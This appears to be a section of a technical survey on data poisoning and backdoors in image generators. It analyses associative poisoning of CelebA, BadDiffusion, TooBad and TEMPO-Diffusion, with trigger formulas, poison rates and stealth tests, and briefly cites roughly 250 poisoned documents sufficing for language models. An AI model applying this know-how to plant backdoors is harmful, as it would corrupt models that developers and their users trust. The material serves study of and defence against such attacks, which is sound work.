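Mohus and colleagues give an example using two of CelebA's labels, "high cheekbones" and "male". They replace as many images as the four groups allow. The table gives the shares. Its poisoned column and last two rows are recomputed from the paper's rounded figures.

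| Share of training images | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones, male | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| High cheekbones, not male | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| No high cheekbones, male | 0.29 | 0 |
| No high cheekbones, not male | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| All with high cheekbones | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All male | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MCC | −0.24 | 0.94 |
| MI | 0.03 | 0.57 |

The paper itself gives the clean MCC as −0.25. Men in the clean training set tended slightly not to have the "high cheekbones" label, but after the poisoning almost all of them have it. Each of the two replacements takes 35,085 images, so the attacker replaces 70,170 of the 121,599 training images, or 58%.

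A weaker attack requires replacing fewer images. The two features become independent at $\varepsilon = 0.059$, which requires replacing about 12% of the training set. In this example, each percentage point of the set that the attacker replaces adds about 0.02 to the MCC. The share that must be replaced also depends on how common the features are. To raise the MCC from 0 to 0.5, an attacker must replace a quarter of the set if each feature occurs in half of the images, but less than 5% of the set if each occurs in 5% of the images. Mohus and colleagues' example requires many replacements because its features are common, but they suspect that generators reproduce statistical links less faithfully when a category is rare.

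CelebA doesn't contain enough images of men with high cheekbones for the full swap. *Causality–Δ* (2026) reports that the collection has more than 200,000 images, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. If 13% show men with high cheekbones, CelebA has about 26,000 such images, but the poisoned training set needs about 51,000. Mohus and colleagues drew their replacements from a held-out fifth of the collection, which would contain about 5,300. Each of those would have to appear six or seven times among the replacements, and a search for duplicates would expose them.

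Mohus and colleagues acknowledge that, without duplicates, the number of held-out images limits the attack. An attacker with more portraits would be less constrained.

### What the generators learned

The experiments used Diffusion-GAN, a GAN trained with diffusion noise, and DDPM-IP, a diffusion model. Both were trained on images of only 64×64 pixels. The datasets were CelebA and Recipe1M, a collection of recipes with photographs of the food, where the features are ingredients. For every configuration, Mohus and colleagues trained ten clean and ten poisoned models with different random seeds. Each model took four to eight days to train on a single graphics processor.

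Nobody could label all the outputs by hand, so classifiers did it. The table shows the average links they found in the generated images.

| Features | Generator | MCC, clean | MCC, poisoned | MI, clean | MI, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open / lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| High cheekbones / male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 | 0.009 | 0.093 |
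| Mouth slightly open / lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 | 0.000 | 0.022 |
| High cheekbones / male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Olive oil / eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Vanilla extract / baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 | 0.000 | 0.031 |

All the changes are statistically significant, and the MCC always moves in the intended direction. But the correlations are much weaker in the outputs than in the training data. For cheekbones and men, the MCC is 0.94 in the fully poisoned training set, 0.44 in the GAN's outputs and only 0.16 in the diffusion model's.

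The natural link also weakened, from an MCC of −0.25 in the clean data to −0.135 in the clean GAN's outputs and −0.063 in the clean diffusion model's. So the GAN reproduced about half of the link's strength, whether the link was natural or planted, and the diffusion model reproduced between a sixth and a quarter. This fits the idea that the generator treats the planted link like any other regularity in the data. A better generator, one that copies its training distribution more faithfully, would therefore probably copy more of the payload.

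Mohus and colleagues suggest that the loss occurs because training rewards convincing images more than exact statistics, and because classifier errors weaken the measured link. Errors in CelebA's labels may also contribute, because an attacker who chooses images by label creates a weaker link in the images than in the labels. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) classes "mouth slightly open" as a subjective label, citing an audit that found large errors in it.

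The attack on olive oil and eggs barely worked. Afterwards, the two ingredients still tended to appear together less often than chance would predict, and the MI fell because the attack had only moved them closer to independence. They were also the two features the classifiers recognised least reliably. DDPM-IP has no Recipe1M results because its training was too unstable to reproduce the dataset.

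Mohus and colleagues also tried the attack on features that vary continuously, namely the average amounts of red, green and blue in a portrait. Exchanging the green values of images $i$ and $j$ would leave the averages alone and change the covariance of red ($X$) and green ($Y$) by

$$\Delta\text{cov} = \tfrac{1}{n}(X_i-X_j)(Y_j-Y_i).$$

Real photographs rarely have exactly the required colours, so the attacker has to use the nearest available ones.

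Of six colour attacks on the GAN, only one, which weakened the link between red and green, significantly changed both the correlation and the MI. Of the three attacks Mohus and colleagues tried on the diffusion model, the two meant to weaken a link succeeded, but the one meant to strengthen the link between green and blue weakened it instead. It also left a trace by significantly raising the average green and blue values of the outputs.

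### How much of the data must the attacker control?

A swap of 58% is realistic only for someone who publishes the whole dataset. Mohus and colleagues therefore repeated the lipstick attack on the GAN with an attacker who controls only part of the training set. They varied that part in steps of 5%, again with ten models at each step.

| Share the attacker controls | p-value for the change in MCC |
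|---|---|
| 5% | 0.162 |
| 10% | 0.038 |
| 15% | 0.017 |
| 20% | 0.002 |
| 25% | below 0.001 |
| 30% | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if poisoning had no effect. The attack had a detectable effect at 10% control and above, by the usual threshold of 0.05. It may also have an effect at 5% that is too small to detect with ten models. Mohus and colleagues describe the relation between control and effect as fairly linear, so 5% control probably shifts the link about half as much as 10%.

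A significant effect can still be small. In the cheekbones example, an attacker who controlled 10% of the data and made every possible swap within it would raise the training set's MCC by about 0.12. If half of that increase carried over to the GAN's outputs, their MCC would rise by about 0.06. Some other attacks change a generator's behaviour with far fewer images, but they rely on altered or purpose-made images.

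### Did anything else change?

Mohus and colleagues test stealth by comparing the feature frequencies and FID of the clean and poisoned models. A significant difference counts as a failure. They use the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the results of all 20 models together to check whether one group tends to rank higher.

The frequencies passed the test in all six configurations, but the test can miss real changes when models vary as widely as these did. In the cheekbones experiment, the share of outputs with high cheekbones ranged from 5.8% to 50.6% across the 20 GANs, with a median of about 21%, compared with 45% in the training data. A shift of several percentage points could therefore go unnoticed. The variation would also protect a real attacker, since a victim who found too few high cheekbones in the outputs would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

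FID differed significantly between poisoned and unpoisoned models in three of six configurations. It was higher for the poisoned GANs in both CelebA experiments and lower in the vanilla and baking soda experiment. Neither diffusion model experiment showed a significant difference.

Mohus and colleagues argue that these differences wouldn't expose an attacker, because a real victim has no clean models for comparison. That is fair, but it means the stealth depends partly on the victim lacking that comparison. They also computed each FID against the model's own training set, so the reference set for each poisoned model was itself poisoned. They judged visual quality from sample pictures and did not run a trial with human viewers.

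### Features that come along

A real photograph also brings in features that the attacker didn't choose. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of the collection's labels, groups high cheekbones with smiling as expressions. In *Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets*, Prabhu, Yap and colleagues (2019) used the generator Glow to push portraits towards high cheekbones, and the faces also became slightly more smiling and feminine. An attacker who adds thousands of photographs of men with high cheekbones therefore probably adds many smiling men, which also changes the link between smiling and being male.

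The meaning of the "high cheekbones" label is unclear. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two people independently labelled 1,000 images and disagreed about high cheekbones in 512, about as often as if they had guessed. Yet Mohus and colleagues' classifier predicted CelebA's own label well, scoring 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier may rely partly on smiles, in which case some of the measured payload is a link between men and smiling.

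In Mohus and colleagues' mathematics, an attacker can avoid such side effects by swapping only between images that agree on every other labelled feature. All other feature pairs then keep their frequencies. But the more features the attacker holds fixed, the fewer matching images remain, which is why they did not test their multi-feature attack. With the simpler swap, a defender who never checks the targeted pair might still notice a change in a related one.

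### What must a detector know?

Whether a detector notices the swap depends on what it knows about the clean data.

| What the detector knows about the clean data | Numbers needed for 40 features | Does the swap show? |
|---|---|---|
| How many images there are | 1 | No |
| How often each feature occurs | 40 | No |
| How often each pair of features occurs together | 780 | Yes |

With labelled images, a victim can easily count how often each pair of features occurs together. For 40 features there are 780 pairs, and counting them in 121,599 images takes about 95 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Mohus and colleagues think a victim could realistically know only how often each feature occurs on its own, because the resources needed to count features that occur together grow exponentially. That is true if combinations of every size are counted, since 40 features have more than a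 trillion, but the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of features. The main obstacles are getting the labels and knowing which links between features are normal.

The full swap would be easy to find even without clean data. According to *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, the strongest positive correlation among 39 of the labels is 0.802, between heavy makeup and lipstick, so a value of 0.94 would be the highest. A curator who sorted the men by the cheekbone label would find none without high cheekbones. The weaker attack, in which the attacker controls 10% of the data, only moves the MCC from −0.25 to about −0.13, which looks unremarkable. Every image is genuine in both cases, so whether the attack can be detected from the dataset depends on the size of the payload.

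### The proposed defence

Existing defences mostly search for individual images that look odd or that cause unusual activity in the model. Mohus and colleagues expect these to fail here, because the payload lies in how often features appear together across the whole set. They propose that defenders measure how strongly each pair of labelled features is linked and flag the most extreme pairs. Defenders would then make the features in each flagged pair independent of each other by resampling the data, correcting labels or running associative poisoning in reverse. A small trusted dataset or an expert could help them decide which pairs are suspicious.

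The method has three stated limitations: it needs labels, it can shrink the dataset, and it can mistake natural links for planted ones. In CelebA, for example, the check would flag the link between makeup and lipstick, and also the one between male and lipstick, which have a correlation of −0.789. Forcing makeup and lipstick to be independent could alone require replacing up to 40% of the images, and the generator would learn a false picture of how people wear them.

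The check can also miss an attack that removes a link between attributes. Once the attacker has replaced 12% of the images to make cheekbones and maleness independent, the pair falls in the middle of the distribution, where nobody would flag it. Correcting labels also doesn't help a generator that trains only on the images.

*Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) offers some support for resampling. It dealt with a natural link in CelebA, where women smile more often than men. Because of this link, removing a smile from a generated face also made the face look more male. Duplicating images until the groups were balanced removed this effect. But the paper used the balanced data only to compute a "smile" direction in a model's latent space, so it doesn't show that a generator retrained on balanced data would lose a planted link.

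Comparing the dataset with trusted images seems more promising than searching for extreme pairs, because it can also reveal that a link is missing. A random sample of about 2,000 clean, labelled images would estimate a weak correlation to within roughly 0.02, which is precise enough to detect the weaker attack's shift of 0.12, even after allowing for 780 comparisons. Mohus and colleagues doubt that defenders can get images that are guaranteed clean. The sample would also have to come from the same kind of source. Passport photographs, for example, contain far fewer smiles than pictures of celebrities, and their natural links would differ even without poisoning.

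## How does the amount of poison affect the payload and the generator's quality?

In the associative attack of Mohus and colleagues, an attacker had to control about a tenth of the data before the effect became detectable. Other attacks work with far less, but a poison rate is hard to interpret without measurements of both the payload and the generator's quality in the same model.

Most measurements of how the amount of poison affects the payload and the generator's quality come from attacks in which the attacker controls both the training and the data. The attacker modifies the loss to treat poisoned samples differently, and these samples don't need to pass as clean images to an outsider. The resulting curves show how much poison a network can be trained on and still work.

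### Backdoored GANs

An early result of this type has no poison rate. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) trained GANs with two discriminators. One compared the generator's ordinary outputs with the full training set, and the other compared outputs from triggered random vectors with images the attacker had chosen. The generator's loss weighted both discriminators equally. The trigger was a value of −100 in the last position of the random vector. Ordinary values almost never fall outside ±5, so nobody would set off the payload by chance.

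The backdoored GANs had an FID of 4.4 on MNIST handwritten digits, 8.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CelebA. These scores were 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's on MNIST and 1–2% better on the other two, which is close enough to call unchanged. But the payload was easy to learn because the attacker's images were a subset of the ordinary training data: the digits 0 to 4, three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or the women in CelebA. The generator only had to learn when to limit its output to images it could already make, so the result is weak evidence about payloads from outside the dataset.

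### BadDiffusion

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) gives a full curve of how the amount of poison affects the payload and image quality in diffusion models. In its attack, BadDiffusion, the attacker trains or fine-tunes a model and publishes it. When the input noise contains a trigger, the model generates a fixed target picture $y$.

For clean samples, the training is the usual noise prediction. For a poisoned sample, the attacker stamps the trigger on a clean image to get $r$, and then mixes

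$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

At low noise levels, the mixture is mostly the target. As the noise grows, the stamped image gradually replaces the target. The attacker also changes what the network has to predict, so that denoising leads from the stamped image back to the target. A victim's ordinary training code has no term for $r$, so an attacker can't reproduce this training by supplying images alone.

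The table shows results on CIFAR-10 after 50 epochs of fine-tuning. FID compares 10,000 untriggered outputs with the 50,000 clean training images. The payload error is the mean squared error between triggered outputs and the target. The triggers are a plain grey box and a stop sign, and the targets are a picture of a hat and a simple box in the corner.

| Poison rate | Grey box, hat: FID | Payload error | Grey box, corner: FID | Payload error | Stop sign, hat: FID | Payload error |
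|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (before fine-tuning) | 14.83 | 0.241 | 14.83 | 0.106 | 14.83 | 0.241 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | 9.92 | 0.053 | 8.32 | 0.080 |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.0070 | 10.98 | 0.0026 | 7.57 | 0.0043 |
| 20% | 8.89 | 0.00001 | 12.86 | 0.00015 | 8.17 | 0.00049 |
| 30% | 9.14 | under 0.00001 | 14.78 | 0.00002 | 7.77 | 0.00009 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 0.00001 | 20.10 | 0.00002 | 7.77 | 0.00001 |
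| 70% | 11.97 | under 0.00001 | 28.52 | under 0.00001 | 7.83 | under 0.00001 |
| 90% | 19.09 | under 0.00001 | 55.42 | under 0.00001 | 7.77 | under 0.00001 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that a 5% poison rate is enough in most settings, but it seems too low for the grey box and the hat. At 5%, the payload error is still two-thirds of the clean model's, and the SSIM between output and target is only 0.31. Both figures are consistent with about a third of the outputs being perfect hats and the rest being unrelated to hats. A separate table in the same paper gives an error of 0.074 and an SSIM of 0.68 for the same setting, which would correspond to roughly two-thirds hats. So at around 5%, the results appear to change sharply with the poison rate and can vary considerably between sets of runs. By 10%, nearly all the outputs match the target.

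The drop in FID from 14.83 to 8.53 may be due entirely to extra training rather than poison, because the 0% row is the downloaded model before any fine-tuning. A fair baseline is a model fine-tuned for 50 epochs on clean images. Chou and colleagues trained one and report its FID as "about 28.59", yet they call it better than the original model's 14.83. Lower FID is better, so at least one of those statements is wrong. If the correct value is near 8.6, which would fit their remarks, then low poison rates barely changed FID, but that value is a guess.

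### Why the payload saturates before quality falls

The payload is a single picture of a hat, so every poisoned sample trains the model to produce the same image. Once the model draws the hat almost exactly, more poison can hardly improve the result. The ordinary task covers 50,000 different images, but the model had learned them before the attack and needs clean samples mainly to avoid forgetting them.

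Raising the share of poison from 5% to 20% quadruples the number of poisoned samples but removes only a sixth of the clean ones. The payload improves greatly, and FID barely changes. Going from 50% to 90% less than doubles the poisoned samples and removes four-fifths of the remaining clean ones. Over this range, FID for the hat rises from 10.25 to 19.09.

This can't be the whole explanation, because FID stays below 8.4 even at 90% when the trigger is the stop sign. For the corner target at 50%, FID was 20.10 with the grey box but 8.14 with the stop sign. Chou and colleagues suggest that a simple trigger makes training collapse more easily, and that a colourful or complex target protects the model from overfitting to it. Perhaps the network has trouble distinguishing a flat grey square in the noise from ordinary noise, so what it learns about the target also affects untriggered images. Over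 most of the range, the choice of trigger and target mattered more for quality than the poison rate.

A bigger trigger can also substitute for more poison. In a test that appears to use the 5% rate, widening the grey box from 14 to 18 pixels cut the payload error for the hat from 0.160 to 0.013. Shrinking it to 4 pixels raised the error to 0.233, about the same as a clean model's.

On CelebA-HQ portraits, with eyeglasses as the trigger and a cat as the target, the payload error fell from 0.385 to 0.003 at a poison rate of 20% and to 0.00002 at 50%. FID went from 8.43 before fine-tuning to 7.43 at the 20% rate and 7.51 at the 50% rate. These are single runs, and they have the same baseline problem.

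The payload is also less robust than it appears in the table, because it depends on the sampler, the procedure that uses a trained model to turn noise into a picture. An attacker who controls the training doesn't control which sampler people use after downloading the model. Chou and colleagues tried other samplers, and at a 10% poison rate, the fast sampler DDIM raised the payload error for one target from 0.009 to 0.128, compared with 0.148 for a clean model.

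### Poisoning only the data

Pan, Yao and colleagues did not change the training code in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023). They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 from scratch and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on two small photograph collections, ImageNette (10 classes) and Caltech15 (15 classes).

Pan and colleagues poisoned ImageNette by taking a share of the images from classes other than garbage trucks, adding a trigger, and captioning them "A photo of a garbage truck". The trigger was either a small black-and-white square or a faint Hello Kitty pattern over the whole picture. This data-only attack has almost no camouflage, because anyone who looks at a church captioned as a garbage truck will see the error. It shows the effect of ordinary training on poisoned images when stealth doesn't matter.

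Pan and colleagues asked a model trained at a 10% poison rate for 1,000 images of garbage trucks and sorted the results with trained classifiers. Only 26.1% were normal pictures of trucks. In the rest, 54.0% of the total showed something else with the trigger, 19.4% showed a truck with the trigger, and 0.5% showed something else without the trigger.

About a quarter of the triggered pictures showed trucks, which is surprising because no real truck in the training set carried a trigger. The model had linked the caption to the trigger separately from the objects in the pictures.

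Pan and colleagues call the rise in triggers "trigger amplification". Comparing 73.4% with the poison rate of 10% would exaggerate it, since all the poisoned images share one caption. The fair baseline is the share of images with the target caption that carry the trigger. If $p$ is the poison rate, counted over the other classes, $N_t$ the number of genuine target images and $N_{nt}$ the number of other images, that share is

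$$p_t = \frac{p\,N_{nt}}{p\,N_{nt}+N_t}$$

Caltech15 has 200 images per class, which leaves 2,800 in the other classes. Ten percent of those is 280, so $p_t$ is 280/(280 + 200), or 58%. The baselines in the table follow from this formula, assuming that ImageNette's classes are equal in size.

| Dataset and poison rate | Trigger in training images with the target caption | Outputs with trigger, wrong object | Outputs with trigger, right object | All outputs with trigger |
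|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette, 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |

The generator draws the trigger about 1.6 to 2.2 times as often as an ideal learner would. Wrong objects are only slightly more common than in the training data, so most of the excess comes from the generator adding the trigger to pictures of the right object. Pan and colleagues found that most triggered outputs on ImageNette showed the right object at poison rates below 5%, while at higher rates most showed the wrong one.

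In the logo attack of Jang and colleagues, by contrast, a logo without a trigger word appeared about half as often as an ideal learner would have drawn it. The captions may explain the difference. Stable Diffusion has a guidance setting that exaggerates the features that distinguish pictures with the requested caption from pictures in general. Pan and colleagues found that a higher setting increased the amplification. Guidance strengthens their trigger because it occurs under only one caption, but it would not strengthen a logo spread over all captions.

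FID hardly registered any of this.

| Model | FID, clean training | FID, square trigger | FID, Hello Kitty trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 5.868 | 5.460 | 6.005 |
| ImageNette, Stable Diffusion | 22.912 | 22.879 | 22.939 |
| Caltech15, Stable Diffusion | 46.489 | 44.260 | 45.351 |

Pan and colleagues computed these values at a poison rate of 10%, using prompts for the classes they had not attacked. This is a reasonable test of utility apart from the payload, but it leaves out the one attacked class, garbage trucks. At least three-quarters of the pictures in that class were spoiled, which any user who asked for a garbage truck would notice.

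They also tried a version closer to real camouflage, in which the triggered images keep their correct captions. This version comes from work on classifiers and adds noise designed to mislead them, but the noise had little effect on the diffusion model. The model again drew the trigger more often than it appeared in the training set, but every output matched its prompt, so without wrong captions the only payload was the visible pattern.

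One experiment gives a rough idea of how much an attacker gains from controlling training. Pan and colleagues used 500 pictures of cats and dogs to compare their method with BadT2I, an attack that also changes the loss and adds a trigger to the text. The payload was a cat together with a small patch.

| Attack | Poison rate | Outputs with the patch | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 10% | 24.8% | 14.9 |
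| BadT2I | 10% | 38.4% | 13.2 |
| Data only | 50% | 76.0% | 15.2 |
| BadT2I | 50% | 87.6% | 13.1 |

Attackers who controlled the loss got a stronger payload and a better FID at both poisoning rates than attackers who could only change the data. The gap is moderate, but the data-only images here were openly mislabelled, so an attacker who needed them to look clean would presumably do even worse.

### Poison and memorisation

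Diffusion models are especially prone to copying training images that occur more than once. Pan and colleagues tested whether this helps a poisoner by putting the trigger on duplicated images instead of random ones. The similarity between the model's outputs and their nearest training images, as measured by the copy detector SSCD, then rose from mostly below 0.3 to well above it.

The payload became only slightly more effective. On ImageNette, the share of triggered outputs with the wrong object rose from 33.8% to 37.8% with 5% poison, and from 54.0% to 54.5% with 10%. On Caltech15, the increases were 2.3 and 3.9 points. The share of correct objects with a trigger also rose slightly each time. With 1,000 images per test, any one of these differences could be due to chance, though all were increases. The experiment provides stronger evidence that poison increases copying than that copying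 makes the poison more effective.

### Below one per cent

The attacks that followed BadDiffusion typically needed poison rates of 10% or more. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, reduced this sharply by choosing the trigger with care. They noticed that some triggers push even a clean model's output a little towards the target by accident, so they search for one that does this as strongly as possible. They adjust a trigger $\delta$ to minimise

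$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\,a(t)\,y + b(t)\,\epsilon - M_\theta(\epsilon+\delta,\,t)\,\big\|^2$$

The first two terms are the target $y$ mixed with noise to level $t$, where $a(t)$ and $b(t)$ set the proportions. $M_\theta(\epsilon+\delta,t)$ is the clean model's output when it starts from triggered noise and denoises to the same level. Fine-tuning then only has to strengthen a tendency the model already has. The search takes about five minutes, compared with two hours for the fine-tuning.

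The table shows how often triggered outputs matched a picture of a hat on CIFAR-10 after 50 epochs, with two earlier attacks for comparison.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images out of 50,000 | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 500 | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 94% |
| 3% | 1,500 | 3% | 7% | 93% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 38% | 16% | 98% |
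| 10% | 5,000 | 96% | 74% | 99% |

VillanDiffusion, which generalises BadDiffusion, shows the same steep rise between 5% and 10% poison. When the older attacks failed, the models produced black images with stray artefacts, which still scored well on MSE and SSIM. Truong and Le discarded those scores because they were misleading. A low payload error is therefore weak evidence that an attack worked unless someone has also looked at the images.

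With a cat or a stop sign as the target, TooBad still reached success rates of 66% and 63% at a poison rate of 0.2%. On CelebA-HQ, it reached 98% at a 5% poison rate. Noise conditional score networks, an older family of models, were much harder to poison. TooBad needed a 25% poison rate to reach a 69% success rate on them, though both rival attacks failed completely at that rate.

Truong and Le compared the three attacks at poison rates from 0.2% to 5%, and TooBad's models had both the lowest FID and the lowest payload error. This comparison ranks the attacks but doesn't measure how much the poison lowered the generator's quality relative to the same fine-tuning on clean images.

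The "imperceptible trigger" in the paper's title is a small shift in the model's input noise. Truong and Le shift at most a fifth of the noise values, each by no more than 0.15, mainly so that programs that examine a finished model can't reconstruct the trigger. All three programs they tested missed the backdoor. These results don't show whether someone browsing the training images would notice anything.

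Truong and Le's attacker also fine-tunes the model and publishes it, so they can poison as much of the data as they like. For that attacker, the benefit of a low poison rate is a shorter training run and perhaps better quality. Truong and Le argue that a low rate makes the attack practical because attackers can usually poison only a small part of the data. That would matter most to an outsider who controls only the data, but an outsider can't change the loss as TooBad requires.

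### From the generator to a classifier

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor for generators whose output developers use to train other models. The paper argues that triggers in the input noise are of little use to an attacker because the victim's machine generates the noise. Its own trigger is a 4×4-pixel pattern that random noise resembles often enough to set off the payload in normal use.

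The attacker again trains and publishes the model. The trigger is active only in part of the denoising process and affects only one class. The payload is a magenta square, which Aiken and colleagues chose because software can count it easily. In the "one-to-one" version, a request for one class sometimes produces an image of a different class with the square. In the "same-class" version, the object belongs to the requested class, and in the "all-to-one" version, it can belong to any class. A classifier trained on the generated images tends to assign anything with a magenta square to the requested class.

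The table covers CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CALISA (a new collection of Canadian and US signs). FID and classifier accuracy are relative to clean training.

| Dataset and version | Requested images with the payload | Change in FID | Attack success on the classifier | Change in classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one | 28.5% | +0.22 | 90.6% | −1.4 points |
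| CIFAR-10, same-class | 8.8% | +0.19 | 96.5% | −1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 15.0% | −1.79 | 95.0% | −1.3 |
| GTSRB, one-to-one | 22.3% | −1.03 | 80.3% | −0.4 |
| GTSRB, same-class | 11.5% | −1.00 | 28.4% | +0.1 |
| GTSRB, all-to-one | 6.2% | −0.81 | 98.5% | −0.6 |
| CALISA, one-to-one | 2.7% | −0.33 | 100% | −0.7 |
| CALISA, same-class | 11.7% | −0.29 | 64.4% | −0.9 |
| CALISA, all-to-one | 18.4% | −0.20 | 86.9% | −0.7 |

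Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one version doesn't work as intended, because the square also misleads the classifier on classes it shouldn't affect.

In the CALISA one-to-one row, 2.7% of one class is poisoned. With 1,000 generated images for each of 40 classes, that is about 27 of 40,000 images, or 0.07%, which can hardly change FID. The poison rate also doesn't reliably predict the attack's success. With DDIM sampling the rate was higher, at 3.9%, but the attack succeeded only 54% of the time.

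The effect on quality was also larger with DDIM, which raised FID by 1.8 to 3.2 points on CIFAR-10. With four other fast samplers, FID rose by 4 to 6 points on GTSRB. Aiken and colleagues call the effect on FID negligible in all cases, which fits the table above better than it fits these results.

They varied the size of the trigger instead of the poison rate. On GTSRB, a 4×4 pattern set off the payload in about 15% of ordinary requests, and an 8×8 pattern in about 1%. In BadDiffusion, by contrast, a larger trigger helped the attack. The attacker there supplies the trigger, so it should be easy for the model to detect, whereas here the trigger has to appear by chance, which is more likely if it is small.

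Pan and colleagues found that a generator can filter out poison. A classifier trained directly on their ImageNette data, with 1% poison and the square trigger, gave the attacker's label to 87.1% of triggered images. When they trained it on the poisoned generator's outputs instead, the rate fell to 0.65%. They attribute this to the outputs being mostly correctly labelled pictures with a trigger. The filtering was less effective in other settings, with the rate reaching 55.6% at 5% poison, and 47.7% with the Hello Kitty trigger on Caltech15 even at 1% poison. The same-class results of Aiken and colleagues also show that correctly labelled pictures with a trigger can be enough to mislead a classifier.

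### Does the share or the number matter?

BadDiffusion and TooBad varied the poison rate on a dataset of fixed size, so the share and the number of poisoned images rose together. A simple count helps to separate them. Suppose $n$ of $N$ training images are poisoned and training runs for $S$ steps with $B$ images per step. The model then processes a poisoned sample about

$$\frac{n}{N}\,B\,S$$

times. If the number of steps is fixed, the share $n/N$ decides. If the developer makes a fixed number of passes $e$ through the data, then $S = eN/B$, and the count becomes $n\,e$, which doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

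Chou and colleagues' results at different stages of training suggest that this count is a good predictor. The table uses the grey box and the hat on CIFAR-10, with the count calculated from the poison rate and the number of epochs.

| Poison rate | Epochs | Poisoned samples processed | Payload error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 50,000 | 0.164 |
| 5% | 40 | 100,000 | 0.073 |
| 20% | 10 | 100,000 | 0.084 |
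| 20% | 20 | 200,000 | 0.0071 |
| 50% | 10 | 250,000 | 0.0007 |
| 20% | 30 | 300,000 | 0.0006 |
| 50% | 20 | 500,000 | 0.00004 |
| 20% | 50 | 500,000 | 0.00001 |

Rates of 5% and 20% give nearly the same error once the model has processed 100,000 poisoned samples. The corner target follows this pattern less closely. Training from scratch for 400 epochs also fits the pattern. At a poison rate of 5%, the model processed a million poisoned samples and the payload error was 0.000003, far below the 0.158 after 50 epochs of fine-tuning. But the number of poisoned samples needed depends heavily on the attack. TooBad succeeded 68% of the time after only 5,000 poisoned samples (100 images seen 50 times each).

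In the 2025 work on language models, about 250 poisoned documents were enough across models of different sizes. If each model is trained on its data once, as is usual, the number of poisoned documents equals the number of times it processes a poisoned sample, regardless of the size of the clean dataset. The result fits the formula, but the figure of 250 holds only for text.

For image generators, the SilentBadDiffusion experiments come closest to directly testing whether the share of poisoned images matters, rather than just their number. With the number held at about 118, copies became far rarer as the clean set grew. Either the share mattered or something that changed with it did, such as how many times the model trained on each poisoned image. Nightshade's low sample counts are also hard to interpret, because its poison competes only with clean images of the same concept. Settling the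 question would require enlarging the clean set while holding constant both the number of poisoned images and the number of times the model trains on each one.

An outsider who poisons a public dataset can choose the number of poisoned images but not how long the victim trains. A hundred poisoned images that have no effect in a short fine-tuning run might work in one that lasts ten times as long.

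## What do data owners' invisible marks show about the same trade-off?

Like an outside poisoner, someone who publishes photographs can alter them before release but cannot control how a generator trains on them. An owner who suspects that developers will train on the photographs without permission can hide a mark in them and later look for it in the generator's output, rather than damage the generator as Nightshade does for artists. Companies that release generators can also use marks to recognise pictures their own models made.

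A mark has to meet the same three conditions as an attacker's poison, but its payload is easier to measure because it can be a string of ones and zeros. Bit accuracy is the share of the string that a decoder reads correctly from a generated image, where guessing gives 50%.

### A string in every training image

Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, showed that GANs can pick up such a string from their training images. They first train two networks together. The encoder $E$ takes an image $x$ and a random string $w$ of 100 bits and returns a slightly altered image. The decoder $D$ reads the string back. Both learn to minimise

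$$L_{\text{BCE}}\big(w,\,D(E(x,w))\big)+\lambda\,\|E(x,w)-x\|_2^2$$

The first term grows with errors in the recovered string and the second with changes to the pixels, so $\lambda$ sets the balance between payload and stealth. Yu and colleagues start with $\lambda=0$, because otherwise the encoder doesn't learn to embed the string accurately. Once the decoder gets 95% of the bits right, they raise $\lambda$ to 10.

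The developer then chooses one string, writes it into every training image and trains a GAN on those images with the GAN's usual training code. The developer runs the decoder on the GAN's outputs to check whether it can recover the string. The table compares these GANs with ones trained on unmarked images. FID uses unmarked photographs as the reference set in both cases.

| Training images | Generator | Bit accuracy | FID, unmarked | FID, marked |
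|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ProGAN | 98% | 14.09 | 14.38 |
| CelebA | StyleGAN | 99% | 8.98 | 9.72 |
| CelebA | StyleGAN2 | 99% | 6.41 | 6.23 |
| Bedrooms | ProGAN | 93% | 29.16 | 32.58 |
| Bedrooms | StyleGAN | 98% | 24.95 | 25.71 |
| Bedrooms | StyleGAN2 | 99% | 13.92 | 14.71 |
| Cats | ProGAN | 98% | 45.22 | 48.97 |
| Cats | StyleGAN | 99% | 33.45 | 34.01 |
| Cats | StyleGAN2 | 99% | 31.01 | 32.60 |
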